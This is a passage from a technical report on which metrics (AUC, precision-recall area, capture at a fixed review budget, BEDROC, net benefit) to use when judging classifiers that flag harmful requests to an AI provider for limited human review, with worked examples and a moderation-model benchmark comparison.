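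We can find how many harmful requests each classifier puts in the top 500 by guessing a number and checking it with the formula. The rest of the top 500 are false alarms. For b = 1, a guess of 49 means 451 false alarms, which is a false positive rate of 451/999,900, or 0.0451%. Φ⁻¹ of that rate is −3.319, so the formula gives a capture rate of Φ(3.290 − 3.319) = Φ(−0.029), or 49%, which matches the guess. For b = 1.5, a guess of 22 means 478 false alarms and a capture rate of Φ(4.194 − 1.5 × 3.303) = Φ(−0.761), or 22%. For b = 0.6, a guess of 76 means 424 false alarms and a capture rate of Φ(2.713 − 0.6 × 3.337) = Φ(0.711), or 76%.

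| b | Mean harmful score (μ) | Standard deviation (σ) | Captured in 500 reviews | Captured at a 1% false positive rate | Captured at a 10% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.80 | 0.67 | 22 | 76 | 98.8 |
| 1 | 3.29 | 1.00 | 49 | 83 | 97.8 |
| 0.6 | 4.52 | 1.67 | 76 | 91 | 97.4 |

The score of the 500th request is about 3.3 in all three cases. When b is 1.5, the scores of harmful requests cluster tightly around a mean of 2.80, so most are just below 3.3. When b is 0.6, the scores spread widely around a higher mean. Most are well above 3.3, but a few are so low that those requests are hard to tell from ordinary traffic. These low scores are why the last column reverses the order. To catch 99 of the 100 harmful requests, the classifier with b = 0.6 would raise about 260,000 false alarms a day, and the one with b = 1.5 about 107,000. The AUC includes the second classifier's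 advantage here in full, although a team with 500 reviews could not use it.

A classifier with a higher AUC can even have a much lower capture rate. If the classifier with b = 1.5 improved until its AUC was 0.995, it would find 37 harmful requests a day, while one with b = 0.6 and an AUC of 0.98 would find 65.

Real scores may not follow this model. The calculation assumes that some order-preserving rescaling makes both groups normal, even if the raw scores aren't. This has to hold far out in the tail, which only one harmless request in 2,000 reaches. A provider therefore shouldn't trust a capture rate predicted by fitting the model to a small test set.

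### The case for the AUC

Defenders of the AUC reply that its independence from the base rate is a strength, and that workload is a separate matter. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with two groups of patients. Scores are distributed the same way among the ill in both groups, and likewise among the healthy, but half of the first group is ill and 5% of the second. The AUC is 0.934 in both, although at the same threshold 94 of 100 alerts are correct in the first group and fewer than 48 in the second. Researchers can therefore use the AUC to compare results from places where the disease is not equally common.

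In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (2024), Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues replied to Saito and Rehmsmeier by simulating classifiers of three strengths on 10,000 cases each, with one positive case for every 1, 9 or 99 negative ones. Over 1,000 repetitions, each classifier's typical AUC stayed the same at every mix, while the area under its precision-recall curve changed drastically. In another simulation, the same point on the ROC curve corresponded to a precision of 0.87 with nine negative cases per positive one and 0.39 with 99. They argued that the ROC curve hides nothing, because anyone who knows the base rate can calculate precision from the two rates it plots.

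Richardson and colleagues are right on the narrow point that rarity does not inflate the AUC, but some recent papers still suggest that it does. *VAE-Inf* (2026), which presents a method for imbalanced data, cites Saito and Rehmsmeier and warns that abundant normal cases may dominate the AUC.

However, adding requests that are easy to recognize as harmless does raise the AUC. In a second experiment, on predicting which parts of an antibody bind to its target, Richardson and colleagues added negative cases that all scored very low. This raised the AUC but left the area under the precision-recall curve unchanged. They regard the rise as correct because the task had become easier on average.

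Adding easy harmless requests to a test set can raise the AUC without helping reviewers find more harmful ones. Suppose a test set has 100 harmful requests and 10,000 harmless ones that resemble them, and the AUC is 0.80. The provider then adds 989,900 everyday requests, such as recipes and holiday plans, all of which score below every harmful request. Each harmful request now outscores all of the new ones and, on average, 80% of the old ones, so the AUC rises to (8,000 + 989,900)/999,900, or 0.998. If the 500 highest-scored requests all came from the original set, the same 500 are still at the top, and reviewers find as many harmful ones as before. Live traffic to an AI model contains many such everyday requests, so a very high AUC on it may mostly reflect the classifier's ability to tell harmful requests from obviously harmless ones.

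The firmest defence of the AUC comes from medicine. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), Van Calster, Collins and colleagues reviewed 32 performance measures and concluded that "there are no grounds to call AUROC misleading" (AUROC is another name for the AUC). In their view, critics confuse how rare an event is with how serious different errors are, which the AUC isn't meant to reflect. They also argue that the precision-recall area has no clear interpretation and mixes the quality of the ranking with the base rate. The published version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), still lists the AUC among the few measures that every study should report.

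But Van Calster and colleagues write that no AUC value can show that a model is useful, whether the event is common or rare, and they recommend reporting a measure of practical benefit next to it. They also concede that correctly dismissed negative cases may be largely irrelevant in some applications outside medicine. A queue of flagged requests is probably one of them, since the provider gains nothing when a recipe request drops from rank 400,000 to rank 900,000.

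Their worked example also has little in common with misuse detection. It concerns 894 women with ovarian tumours, 49% of which were malignant. The AUC and the precision-recall area were almost equal, at 0.91 and 0.89. Doctors choose a threshold by weighing the harm of unnecessary surgery against that of a missed cancer, and they can apply it to each patient separately. Van Calster and colleagues mention that limited resources may complicate this. With 500 reviews a day, the budget almost entirely determines the threshold, and whether one request gets a review depends on how suspicious the others are.

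### Would the precision-recall area be better?

Critics of the AUC usually recommend the area under the precision-recall curve instead. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that it is not generally better for rare events. Their first theorem writes both areas in a similar form:

AUC = 1 − average of (false positive rate)

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − π) × average of (false positive rate / share of requests flagged)

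The AUC and the precision-recall area are both averages over the harmful requests, and both depend on how many harmless requests score above each harmful one. The AUC divides that number by the total number of harmless requests. The precision-recall area divides it by the number of requests flagged when the threshold is set at the harmful request's score. A false alarm near the top of the list, where few requests have been flagged, therefore lowers the precision-recall area much more than one further down.

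In the list of ten requests from the previous section, the harmful ones are at ranks 2 and 5. One of the eight harmless requests ranks above the first harmful request, and three rank above the second. The AUC is 1 minus the average of 1/8 and 3/8, which is 0.75. The harmless share of the flagged requests is 1/2 at rank 2 and 3/5 at rank 5, so the precision-recall area is 1 minus the average of these shares, which is 0.45. Software often calculates the same area by averaging the precision at the two harmful requests, 50% and 40%.

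The second theorem of McDermott and colleagues concerns the smallest possible improvement to a ranking, swapping a harmful request with a harmless one directly above it. Every such swap raises the AUC by the same amount, but swaps nearer the top raise the precision-recall area more. In the list of ten, moving the harmful request at rank 2 to rank 1 raises the AUC from 0.75 to 0.8125, and so does moving the one at rank 5 to rank 4. The first swap raises the precision-recall area from 0.45 to 0.70, while the second raises it only to 0.50.

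The base rate doesn't appear in this result. The two measures differ in how much weight they give to the top of the list, so McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice should depend on how people will use the scores. They recommend the AUC when nobody knows the use yet, or when missing a positive case is much worse than a false alarm, as in cancer screening. They reason that people who fear missing a case will set a low threshold, so mistakes near the top of the list won't affect which cases they miss. They recommend the precision-recall area when false positives are the worse error and only the most promising cases go forward, as when chemists select molecules for expensive experiments. They limit this second recommendation to settings where fairness between groups isn't a concern, because the measure can favour improvements in groups where positive cases are more common.

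Misuse review fits neither description well, because it combines costly misses with a high threshold, and the guidance treats these as separate cases. Missing a plan for an attack may be far worse than wasting a review, which is a reason to use the AUC. But the provider's staff can read only 0.05% of traffic, so it can't set a low threshold, and mistakes near the top of the ranking determine what the staff miss.

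Neither the AUC nor the precision-recall area measures how many harmful requests reviewers find under a fixed budget. If reviewers read the top 500 requests, they find one more when a harmful request at rank 501 swaps places with a harmless one at rank 500, but the same swap between ranks 2 and 1 makes no difference because they read both anyway. Either swap raises the AUC by one part in a hundred million. If reviewers currently find 60 harmful requests and the 61st is at rank 501, moving it up one place raises the precision-recall area by about 0.0000024. If the first harmful request is at rank 2, moving it to rank 1 raises the area by 0.005, about two thousand times as much. The precision-recall area puts more weight on the part of the list that reviewers can reach, but it also depends heavily on the order within that part, which makes little difference to them.

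The belief that rare events require using the area under the precision-recall curve is nevertheless widespread. In a search of more than 1.5 million papers, McDermott and colleagues found 424 that stated it. Of these, 167 gave no source, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. The most common wrong citation was to Davis and Goadrich, who argued that precision-recall curves can be more informative than ROC curves but did not argue that the area under them is the better summary.

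McDermott and colleagues also answer the complaint that AUC values such as 0.99 are misleadingly high. They point out that when choosing between models, how high the values are doesn't matter as long as better models get higher ones. But AUC can't identify the best of the three classifiers above, because their AUCs are equal even though one finds more than three times as many harmful requests as another.

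Beam found some support for the precision-recall area on different grounds. He simulated how well each measure distinguishes classifiers of similar quality, given the random error in a test set. The AUC usually did better, but the precision-recall area did better for high-quality classifiers of rare events, which would include a good misuse classifier that a provider is refining. In his main simulations, he improved a classifier by adding the same amount to every positive case's score, which raises those scores without changing their spread. The three classifiers above also differ in spread, so his result may not apply to a choice between them.

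Papers from 2026 have not settled the dispute, though some take a middle position. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which describes a competition to detect early cancer in a condition of the gullet, follows McDermott and colleagues in treating neither area as generally preferable, and adds that neither measures the workload that false positives create. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) notes that the AUC favours neither class but doesn't reflect the absolute number of errors.

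### Why the curves agree when the areas do not

Davis and Goadrich showed that the ROC and precision-recall curves contain the same information. Each point on either curve corresponds to one table of four counts, like the table of reviewed and unreviewed requests in the first section. If we know the numbers of harmful and harmless requests, we can recover the table from either point, except when the capture rate is zero. Precision is then zero whether reviewers have read 50 harmless requests or 500, so the precision-recall point doesn't determine the table. A point on a capture-rate curve still does, because the horizontal axis gives the number of reviews.

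They then proved that if one classifier's curve dominates another's on the ROC plot, meaning it is at least as high everywhere, it also dominates on the precision-recall plot, and vice versa. The proof compares the classifiers at the same capture rate. Both have then found the same number of harmful requests, so the one with fewer false alarms has both a lower false positive rate and higher precision. Suppose each has found 60 harmful requests, one with 440 false alarms and the other with 900. The first has a false positive rate of 0.044% and precision of 12%, against 0.090% and 6.25% for the second.

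The same argument applies to the capture-rate curve. At the same capture rate, both classifiers have found the same number of harmful requests, so the one with fewer false alarms has used fewer reviews. In the example, it needs 500 reviews to find 60 harmful requests, and the other needs 960. A classifier that dominates on the ROC plot therefore finds at least as many harmful requests at every review budget, provided both are tested at the same base rate. The base rate matters because a classifier's precision-recall curve is far higher on a balanced test set than on live traffic, even if it ranks requests equally well on both.

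If a provider's new classifier dominates the old one, the areas under the curves are all larger for the new one, so the provider doesn't have to choose which area to use. The areas can rank two classifiers differently only when the curves cross. The ROC curves of the classifiers with b = 1.5 and b = 0.6 cross at a false positive rate of 5%, or about 50,000 false alarms a day. Their capture-rate curves cross at the same capture rate, which takes roughly a hundred times the daily review budget to reach. To the left of that point, the classifier with b = 0.6 always has the higher capture rate.

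Davis and Goadrich built an example with 20 positive and 2,000 negative cases in which the area under the ROC curve (AUC) and the area under the precision-recall curve give opposite rankings of two classifiers. The first classifier ranks more than half of the positive cases very high. Its AUC is 0.813, lower than the second classifier's 0.875, but its area under the precision-recall curve is 0.514, compared with 0.038 for the second. Someone with a small review budget could see from either curve that the first classifier does better at the top of the list, but could not see this from the AUC alone.

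Precision-recall curves need more care to draw because the correct line between two points is curved, whereas on a ROC or capture-rate plot it is straight. In another of Davis and Goadrich's examples, a classifier has found 5 of 20 positive cases with 5 false positives at one threshold, and 10 with 30 false positives at the next. At 7 positive cases found, a straight line between these points gives a precision of 40%, but the correct expected figure is about 32%. The error can be large when points are widely spaced. For a curve drawn from a single point on a dataset with 433 positive and 56,164 negative cases, straight lines gave an area of 0.50, but the correct area was 0.031.

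The area under a capture-rate curve has the same problem as the area under a ROC curve. The accuracy ratio is the AUC on another scale, and the first 500 reviews can contribute less than 0.001 to it. Switching to a capture-rate curve also does not widen the left edge of the plot, where those reviews appear.

Axelsson kept the ROC curve but shortened its false positive axis. He needed a detector that caught 70% of intrusions at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, and compared published results with this target. He ended the axis at 5% in one plot and at 0.01% in another, because the differences would have been too small to see on the full axis. Every result in the first plot had a false positive rate at least ten times too high, while several in the second came close to the target. He also recommended judging false alarms against the number of intrusions one expects to detect, rather than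 against the largest possible number of false alarms. By that standard, a false positive rate of 1% in the running example means 100 false alarms for every harmful request in the traffic, and the rate of 0.044% means 4.4.

Another option is to stretch the low end of the horizontal axis. Saito and Rehmsmeier describe the concentrated ROC plot, which magnifies low false positive rates. With the setting they used in their simulations, it would widen the usable region in the running example only from 0.05% to about 0.35% of the plot. A logarithmic axis widens the region far more, because the step from 1 to 10 reviews gets the same width as the step from 100,000 to 1,000,000. On a capture-rate plot ten centimetres wide, the budget of 500 reviews would lie 4.5 centimetres from the left edge. The three classifiers with an AUC of 0.99 would be easy to tell apart at that point, with capture rates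 of 22%, 49% and 76%.

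## Which number should be reported for a fixed review budget?

A provider choosing between classifiers or reporting to its managers usually wants a number rather than a plot, but the three classifiers with an AUC of 0.99 show that a figure summarizing the whole curve is inadequate. In *How High Does Your Gini Need to Be?*, Tran and Nguyen (2026) make a similar complaint about credit scoring, where lenders almost always judge a model by its Gini coefficient, another name for the accuracy ratio. They write that lenders cannot tell from this figure alone whether a model is good enough to meet their business objectives.

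### One known budget

Let h be the number of harmful requests among the k that reviewers read. In the running example, h is 60 and k is 500. Four common measures are calculated from h.

| Measure | Formula | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Capture rate at k | h / P | 60% |
| Precision at k | h / k | 12% |
| Lift | (h / k) / (P / N) | 1,200 |
| Normalised capture | h / min(k, P) | 60% |

When two classifiers score the same traffic for the same reviewers, N, P and k are the same for both. Each measure is then h multiplied by a constant, so all four put the classifiers in the same order. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, show that adding costs doesn't change this order. They charge c for each false alarm and 1 − c for each missed harmful request, with c between 0 and 1. Reviewers raise k − h false alarms and miss P −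 h harmful requests, so the total cost is

c(k − h) + (1 − c)(P − h) = ck + (1 − c)P − h

Only h depends on the classifier, so a provider with a fixed budget can choose the classifier with the lowest total loss from errors without knowing how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, as long as all misses count equally.

The capture rate shows how much harm gets past the reviewers, here 40 requests a day. Precision is the share of reviewed requests that are harmful, here about one in eight. It is the only one of the four measures that needs no estimate of P, because the reviewers' decisions supply both h and k. Lift compares the classifier with random selection, and here reviewers find 1,200 times as many harmful requests with the classifier. Normalised capture compares the classifier with a perfect ranking, so it shows how much a better classifier could add without new staff.

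Other fields with short review lists use the same measures. *Needle in a Haystack* (2026), on finding rare cancer cells in microscope images, uses the capture rate at k as its primary measure, with a list of 400 places, because one slide can contain around 100,000 cells, too many to check reliably. *Practical RAG Evaluation* (2025), on systems that fetch passages for a language model to read, uses normalised capture and leaves it undefined when no relevant passage exists. A provider needs the same rule for days without harmful requests, when precision is zero but the capture rate would be zero divided by zero.

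### When harmful requests outnumber reviews

Suppose a coordinated campaign raises the number of harmful requests to P = 2,000 while the budget stays at 500. A perfect ranking would capture only 500 of the 2,000, or 25%. A classifier that puts 400 harmful requests in the top 500 has a capture rate of only 20%, but that is 80% of what a perfect ranking would capture.

The same classifier can produce both this result and the 60% on an ordinary day. Suppose it sorts requests into three grades, and each grade receives a fixed share of the harmful requests and a fixed share of the harmless ones.

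| Grade | Share of harmful requests | Share of harmless requests | Ordinary day (harmful / harmless) | Campaign day (harmful / harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20% | 0.010% | 20 / 100 | 400 / 100 |
| Medium | 40% | 0.034% | 40 / 340 | 800 / 339 |
| Low | 40% | 99.956% | 40 / 999,460 | 800 / 997,561 |

On the ordinary day, reviewers read every request graded high or medium, which totals exactly 500. On the campaign day, the requests graded high are enough to fill their budget.

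| Measure | Ordinary day | Campaign day |
|---|---|---|
| Capture rate at 500 | 60% | 20% |
| Precision at 500 | 12% | 80% |
| Lift | 1,200 | 400 |
| Normalised capture | 60% | 80% |

The capture rate and the lift fell by two thirds while precision and normalised capture rose, even though the classifier is no better or worse than before. The four measures agree only when P and k are fixed, so a chart of any one of them over several months reflects changes in traffic and staffing as well as changes in the classifier. A provider can avoid most of this confusion by publishing the counts h, k and N with its estimate of P, so that readers can calculate all four measures.

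Lift is especially hard to compare between datasets because its maximum varies. Drug researchers call lift the enrichment factor and use it when they rank chemical compounds by their likelihood of acting on a target and then test the top of the list. *Structure-Based Virtual Screening* gives the maximum, which in this report's terms is N/k when the budget is at least P and N/P when it is smaller. The maximum is 2,000 on the ordinary day and 500 on the campaign day, but at most 2 on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests.

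Normalised capture has a fixed ceiling of 100%, but it can rise when the budget is cut. Dividing by the smaller of k and P always gives the larger of the capture rate and the precision. As the budget grows, precision usually falls and the capture rate rises, so normalised capture tends to be lowest where k equals P. For the middle one of the three classifiers with an AUC of 0.99, with 100 harmful requests in the traffic, normalised capture is about 84% at 10 reviews, 30% at 100 and 49% at 500. A provider that cut its budget from 100 reviews to 10 would see the figure almost triple, while its reviewers found 8 harmful requests a day instead of 30.

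### A budget that varies

The review budget can change when staff fall ill or have to work on queues for other kinds of abuse. If it could be anything from 300 to 800 reviews, the simplest answer is to report capture at several budgets. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) compares ways of choosing which verdicts to review when language models grade other models' work, using seven budgets between 1% and 20%.

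However, budgets that fall within one group of tied scores add no new evidence. With 300 reviews on the ordinary day, 120 go to the requests that the three-grade classifier graded high, leaving 180 for the 380 graded medium. If reviewers choose those 180 at random, as in *Auditing the Judge* (2026), a paper on reviewing AI answers, they find 20 + 180 × 40/380, or about 39 harmful requests on average. Every figure between 120 and 500 reviews follows from the same counts. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* includes a similar warning about some of its own results.

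To get a single number for a range of budgets, we can cut the accuracy ratio off at a budget share b. The numerator is the area between the classifier's capture-rate curve and the random line from 0 to b. The denominator is the same area for the perfect ranking. The random line has a height equal to the share reviewed, so the area under it is b²/2. The perfect curve has its corner at a reviewed share of π, which gives two cases:

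area under the perfect curve up to b = b − π/2, if b is at least π

area under the perfect curve up to b = b²/(2π), if b is less than π

Subtracting b²/2 from either gives the denominator. With b = 1, it is (1 − π)/2, the same as for the full accuracy ratio.

For the three-grade classifier and 500 reviews, the areas are easier to calculate with the horizontal axis measured in requests, which multiplies every area by N. On the ordinary day, the curve rises to 20% at 120 reviews and to 60% at 500, so the area under it is 120 × 0.1 + 380 × 0.4 = 164. The perfect ranking's area is 500 − 50 = 450, and the random line's is 0.125. The cut-off ratio is therefore 163.875/449.875, or 0.36.

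On the campaign day, the classifier's curve rises in a straight line to 20%, with an area of 50, and the perfect curve rises in a straight line to 25%, with an area of 62.5. Subtracting the random curve's area of 0.125 from each gives a ratio of 49.875/62.375, or 0.80. The full accuracy ratio is 0.60 on both days.

The cut-off ratio depends on the base rate π, because cutting the curves at a fixed share of traffic removes the common factor 1 − π that cancels in the full ratio. The same 500 reviews end at a false positive rate of 0.044% on the ordinary day and 0.010% on the campaign day, so the two numerators cover different parts of the same ROC curve. The denominator also changes, because the perfect curve reaches its corner after 100 reviews on the ordinary day but would need 2,000 on the campaign day. A provider can still use the cut-off ratio to compare classifiers on the same traffic,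 but it should report π and b with the result.

The area under the ROC curve up to a fixed false positive rate doesn't depend on the base rate. Dividing this area by the false positive rate at the cutoff gives the average capture rate up to that point, as *Deep ROC Analysis and AUC as Balanced Average Accuracy* (2021) points out. For the three-grade classifier with a cutoff of 0.044%, this average is 33% on both days. But a fixed false positive rate doesn't fix the number of reviews. Reaching 0.044% takes 500 reviews on the ordinary day and 1,639 on the campaign day. Flores and colleagues also object that nobody has explained why an average should give equal weight to every false positive rate below the cutoff.

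### How the measures weight the ranking

The cut-off accuracy ratio has the same problem. The area under the capture-rate curve up to 500 reviews, divided by 500, is the average capture rate when every budget from 0 to 500 is equally likely. But a team that normally completes 500 reviews doesn't expect all of those budgets to be equally likely.

We can see such assumptions by asking how much a harmful request at rank r adds to each measure. Reviewers find the request on days when they reach rank r, so its contribution to the average capture rate is the chance that the budget is at least r. The table shows this weight in traffic of 1,000,000 requests. The bottom row is for a provider that expects 300 reviews on 20% of days, 500 on 60% and 800 on 20%.

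| Measure | Rank 1 | Rank 250 | Rank 501 | Rank 10,000 | Rank 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture rate at 500 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy ratio cut off at 500 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full accuracy ratio | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| BEDROC, α = 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| Average over stated budgets | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The row for the full accuracy ratio corresponds to a budget that is equally likely to be any share of traffic from none to all. In *Threshold Choice Methods*, Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2011) proved that the expected loss is a linear function of the AUC when the share of cases flagged varies in this way. They regard this as a vindication of the AUC, and Flores and colleagues also recommend it for budgets that nobody knows in advance. But not knowing the exact budget doesn't justify assuming that every share of traffic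 is equally likely, which in the running example would mean an average budget of 500,000 reviews a day, a thousand times what the staff can manage.

BEDROC, short for Boltzmann-enhanced discrimination of ROC, comes from drug screening. Truchon and Bayly (2007) proposed it in *Evaluating Virtual Screening Methods* after showing that the AUC and the area under the capture-rate curve are both poor at comparing methods meant to put active compounds early in the list. BEDROC gives an active compound at rank r the weight e^(−αr/N), averages these weights, and rescales the result so that the worst ranking scores 0 and the best scores 1. The user chooses α, and a larger value puts more of the weight on the top of the list.

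The usual choice of α is 20, which *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) describes as suited to the top 8% of the list. *DrugCLIP* (2023) uses 85, so that the top 2% accounts for 80% of the score. Both values spread the weight over far more of the list than a misuse team can review. Using exponential weights is equivalent to assuming that review budgets follow an exponential distribution with a mean of N/α, which is 50,000 reviews a day for α = 20. The top 500 requests then have only 1% of the total weight. Giving them 80% would require an α of about 3,200.

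The rescaling also makes the score depend on the base rate again. In the formula given by *WelQrate* (2024) with α = 20, the best possible ranking has 20 times the average weight of a random one when active compounds are extremely rare, but only 8.6 times when 10% of compounds are active, because they can't all fit near the top.

*Inference for Hit Enrichment Curves, with Applications to Drug Discovery* (Ash and Hughes-Oliver, 2019) describes a case that shows how BEDROC can mislead. The data had 85 active compounds among about 3,200, and α was 20. A method that combined two scoring programs had a BEDROC of 0.743, against 0.687 for one of those programs, Surflex-dock. But after 32 tests, the combined method had found one fewer active compound than Surflex-dock. It was ahead by five after 321 tests, a tenth of the list, but drug researchers usually plan to test far fewer compounds than that.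 Ash and Hughes-Oliver prefer the hit enrichment curve, another name for the capture-rate curve, because users can directly pick the budgets that matter to them.

Drug researchers still disagree about these measures. *TopU-LBVS* (2026), a benchmark for screening methods, calls the AUC a "secondary, legacy metric" and moves it and BEDROC to an appendix. *Structure-Based Virtual Screening* cites Nicholls, who found that the AUC and BEDROC correlate in screening simulations and concluded that the ROC curve is enough. However, a correlation across many methods doesn't help much in choosing between two classifiers whose curves cross near the budget.

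Truchon and Bayly also criticized the enrichment factor because it ignores the order of compounds on either side of the cutoff. *Molecular function-guided unsupervised similarity-based enrichment for low-data virtual screening* makes the same criticism and reports BEDROC alongside the enrichment factor so that the results depend less on an arbitrary cutoff. The criticism is fair if researchers choose 1% because it is a round number. It matters much less when the cutoff is the number of requests that staff can read, since they will read all 500 whatever their order.

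The table omits average precision, another name for the precision-recall area, because the weight it gives one harmful request depends on where the others rank. *An Efficient Method for Rare Spectra Retrieval in Astronomical Databases* (2016), written for astronomers who can check only a few candidates, uses a version cut off at k, which adds up the precision at each relevant item in the top k and divides by min(k, P). Suppose two classifiers each put 60 of the 100 harmful requests in the top 500, one at ranks 1 to 60 and the other at ranks 441 to 500. Their average precision at 500 is 0.60 and 0.04, and their accuracy ratios cut off at 500 are similar, at 0.63 and 0.04. Reviewers who finish the list find 60 harmful requests with either classifier. The difference in order matters only if they might not finish, or if finding a harmful request a few hours earlier prevents some of the damage.

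A provider whose budget varies should therefore write down the budgets it expects and average the capture rate over them. For the three-grade classifier on ordinary days, capture is 39% at 300 reviews and 60% at both 500 and 800, so the average over the stated budgets is 56%. Someone who disagrees with the budgets can replace them and recalculate, which is harder with an α of 20.

### How large should the budget be?

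All of these measures take the budget, or a distribution of budgets, as given. None of them shows whether 500 reviews a day is too few or too many, because that depends on how much it is worth to find a harmful request and how much a review costs.

Net benefit, a measure from medical decision-making, includes both. It starts from the lowest probability of harm, τ, at which a review is still worth doing. A provider that would spend 100 reviews to find one harmful request has a τ of 1%. At that probability the expected gain and loss balance, so a false alarm must cost τ/(1 − τ) as much as a find is worth, here 1/99. Counted in finds per day,

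net benefit = h − false alarms × τ/(1 − τ)

In the running example, net benefit is 60 − 440/99, or about 55.6. Flores and colleagues give the same formula per case rather than per day. With k fixed, net benefit ranks classifiers in the same order as h, but we can also use it to compare budgets of different sizes. As the budget grows, net benefit rises as long as the next request has a probability of harm above τ, and falls after that.

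This probability is the slope of the capture-rate curve times π. *The Gini-Bayes Connection* traces this rule to a Moody's document from 2000. On the ordinary day, the slope is about 1,667 in the high grade, 1,053 in the medium grade and 0.4 in the low grade. Multiplying these slopes by π, which is 0.0001, gives probabilities of 16.7%, 10.5% and 0.004%. A provider with a τ of 1% should review only the high and medium grades, which takes 500 reviews.

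The provider doesn't need to know τ precisely here, because any value between 0.004% and 10.5% leads to the same budget. This helps because few people could say how many hours of reading one foiled attack is worth. Real scores have more than three levels, so the range would usually be narrower, but the provider can still try a low and a high value of τ and see how much the budget changes.

Flores and colleagues take a similar approach when choosing between models. They ask experts for a plausible range of cost ratios and average the losses over it, rather than using a single ratio. They tested this on models of breast cancer risk, where recommended thresholds for preventive treatment run from 1.66% to 3%. One model, tuned to a 2% threshold, had the lowest error within that range, although it had the highest error over all possible thresholds, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the other three.

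The slope also gives the value of one more reviewer. Suppose each reviewer reads 100 requests a day and costs $200. On the ordinary day, a sixth reviewer would read requests from the low grade and find a harmful one about once every 250 days, so each find would cost roughly $50,000. On the campaign day, the sixth reviewer would start on the medium grade, where 70% of requests are harmful, and each find would cost less than $3. The ordinary day's average precision of 12% doesn't show the value of adding a reviewer, because it corresponds to about eight reviews per find, while the next find would take about 25,000.

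Normalised capture supports the same conclusion. On the campaign day it is 80%, so a better classifier could find at most 100 of the remaining 1,600 harmful requests within the budget. Finding the rest would take more staff. On the ordinary day it is 60%, and a better classifier could find all 40 of the harmful requests that reviewers miss. Spending $50,000 to find one harmful request would be far too much for spam, but perhaps not for a credible plan to release a pathogen.

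Hospitals face the same choice about staff. *Beyond predictive metrics* describes a simulation of emergency department readmissions that uses data from a Los Angeles hospital. Each day, a clinician follows up the two patients with the highest risk among those not already selected. The simulation subtracts the clinician's wages from the expected savings on prevented readmissions, so a hospital can compare the result with the cost of hiring.

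Singh, Shah and Vickers, in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, apply net benefit where capacity is limited, as in an intensive care unit with only three free beds. They call the net benefit that is still achievable under the limit the realized net benefit. On the ordinary day, the limit of 500 reviews doesn't reduce net benefit at a τ of 1%, because the provider would stop there anyway. On the campaign day, the provider would ideally read all 1,639 requests in the top two grades, for a net benefit of about 1,196 finds. With only 500 reviews, the net benefit is 399, a loss equivalent to almost 800 finds.

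A provider can also have more review capacity than is worth using. Flores and colleagues point out that top-k measures assume that more than k cases would benefit from action. If the provider hired enough people to do 2,000 reviews on ordinary days, its capture rate would rise from 60% to 60.06%, and its reviewers would spend three quarters of their time on requests with a 1 in 25,000 chance of being harmful.

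## What do benchmark results say about capture on live traffic?

So far the running example has simply assumed that the classifier captures 60 of the 100 harmful requests. A provider choosing a classifier has to estimate that number, usually from published tests on a few thousand labelled requests. These tests contain a far larger share of harmful requests than live traffic does, and most report F1, a score that combines precision and the capture rate:

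F1 = 2 × precision × capture rate / (precision + capture rate)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. It describes a classifier at one threshold, usually the developer's default, so it doesn't show how the classifier performs when a review team raises the threshold to reduce its workload.

### Equal F1, unequal capture

Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026), in *Iris Content Guard*, present a classifier that the company Reflection built for teams reviewing logged conversations. The classifier gives each request a score between 0 and 1 for each of 14 kinds of harm, and the highest is its overall score. They compared it with seven other open models on their own benchmark of 1,479 harmful and 1,716 safe requests. One of the seven was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model that reads the policy, reasons in writing and then states a verdict. Its score is the probability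 it gives to a "violating" verdict rather than a "safe" one.

The two models had almost the same F1. Ovalle and colleagues then set each model's threshold to the lowest value that flagged at most 10% of the safe requests, and repeated this with a limit of 5%.

| | Iris Content Guard | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| F1 at the default threshold | 88.8% | 88.5% |
| Safe requests flagged by default | 199 (11.6%) | 148 (8.6%) |
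| Harmful requests captured by default | about 1,340 (90.6%) | about 1,291 (87.3%) |
| Captured with at most 10% of safe requests flagged | 1,310 (88.6%) | 1,291 (87.3%) |
| Captured with at most 5% of safe requests flagged | 1,162 (78.6%) | 689 (46.6%) |

The third row follows from the first two, because F1 also equals twice the number captured, divided by the sum of the number captured, the false alarms and all 1,479 harmful requests.

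The 5% limit allows 85 false alarms. To meet it, DeepSeek has to drop at least 63 of its 148 false alarms (43%), and it loses 602 of the 1,291 harmful requests it had caught (47%). Dropping flagged requests at random could have lost about as many. Iris Content Guard drops at least 57% of its false alarms and loses only 13% of the harmful requests it had caught.

Reflection built both Iris Content Guard and the benchmark, so the size of the classifier's lead may not hold elsewhere. On public test sets filtered to match Reflection's policy, the best reasoning model had a slightly higher average F1 than Iris Content Guard. But DeepSeek's fall from 87.3% to 46.6% doesn't depend on how well Iris Content Guard performs, because both scores are DeepSeek's.

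### Scores bunched near 0 and 1

Ovalle and colleagues attribute such falls to reasoning models giving nearly every request a score close to 0 or 1. A ranking depends only on the order of the scores, so this bunching damages it only when a model scores its false alarms as high as the harmful requests it finds. Both are then mixed together at the top of the list, and raising the threshold removes them in similar proportions.

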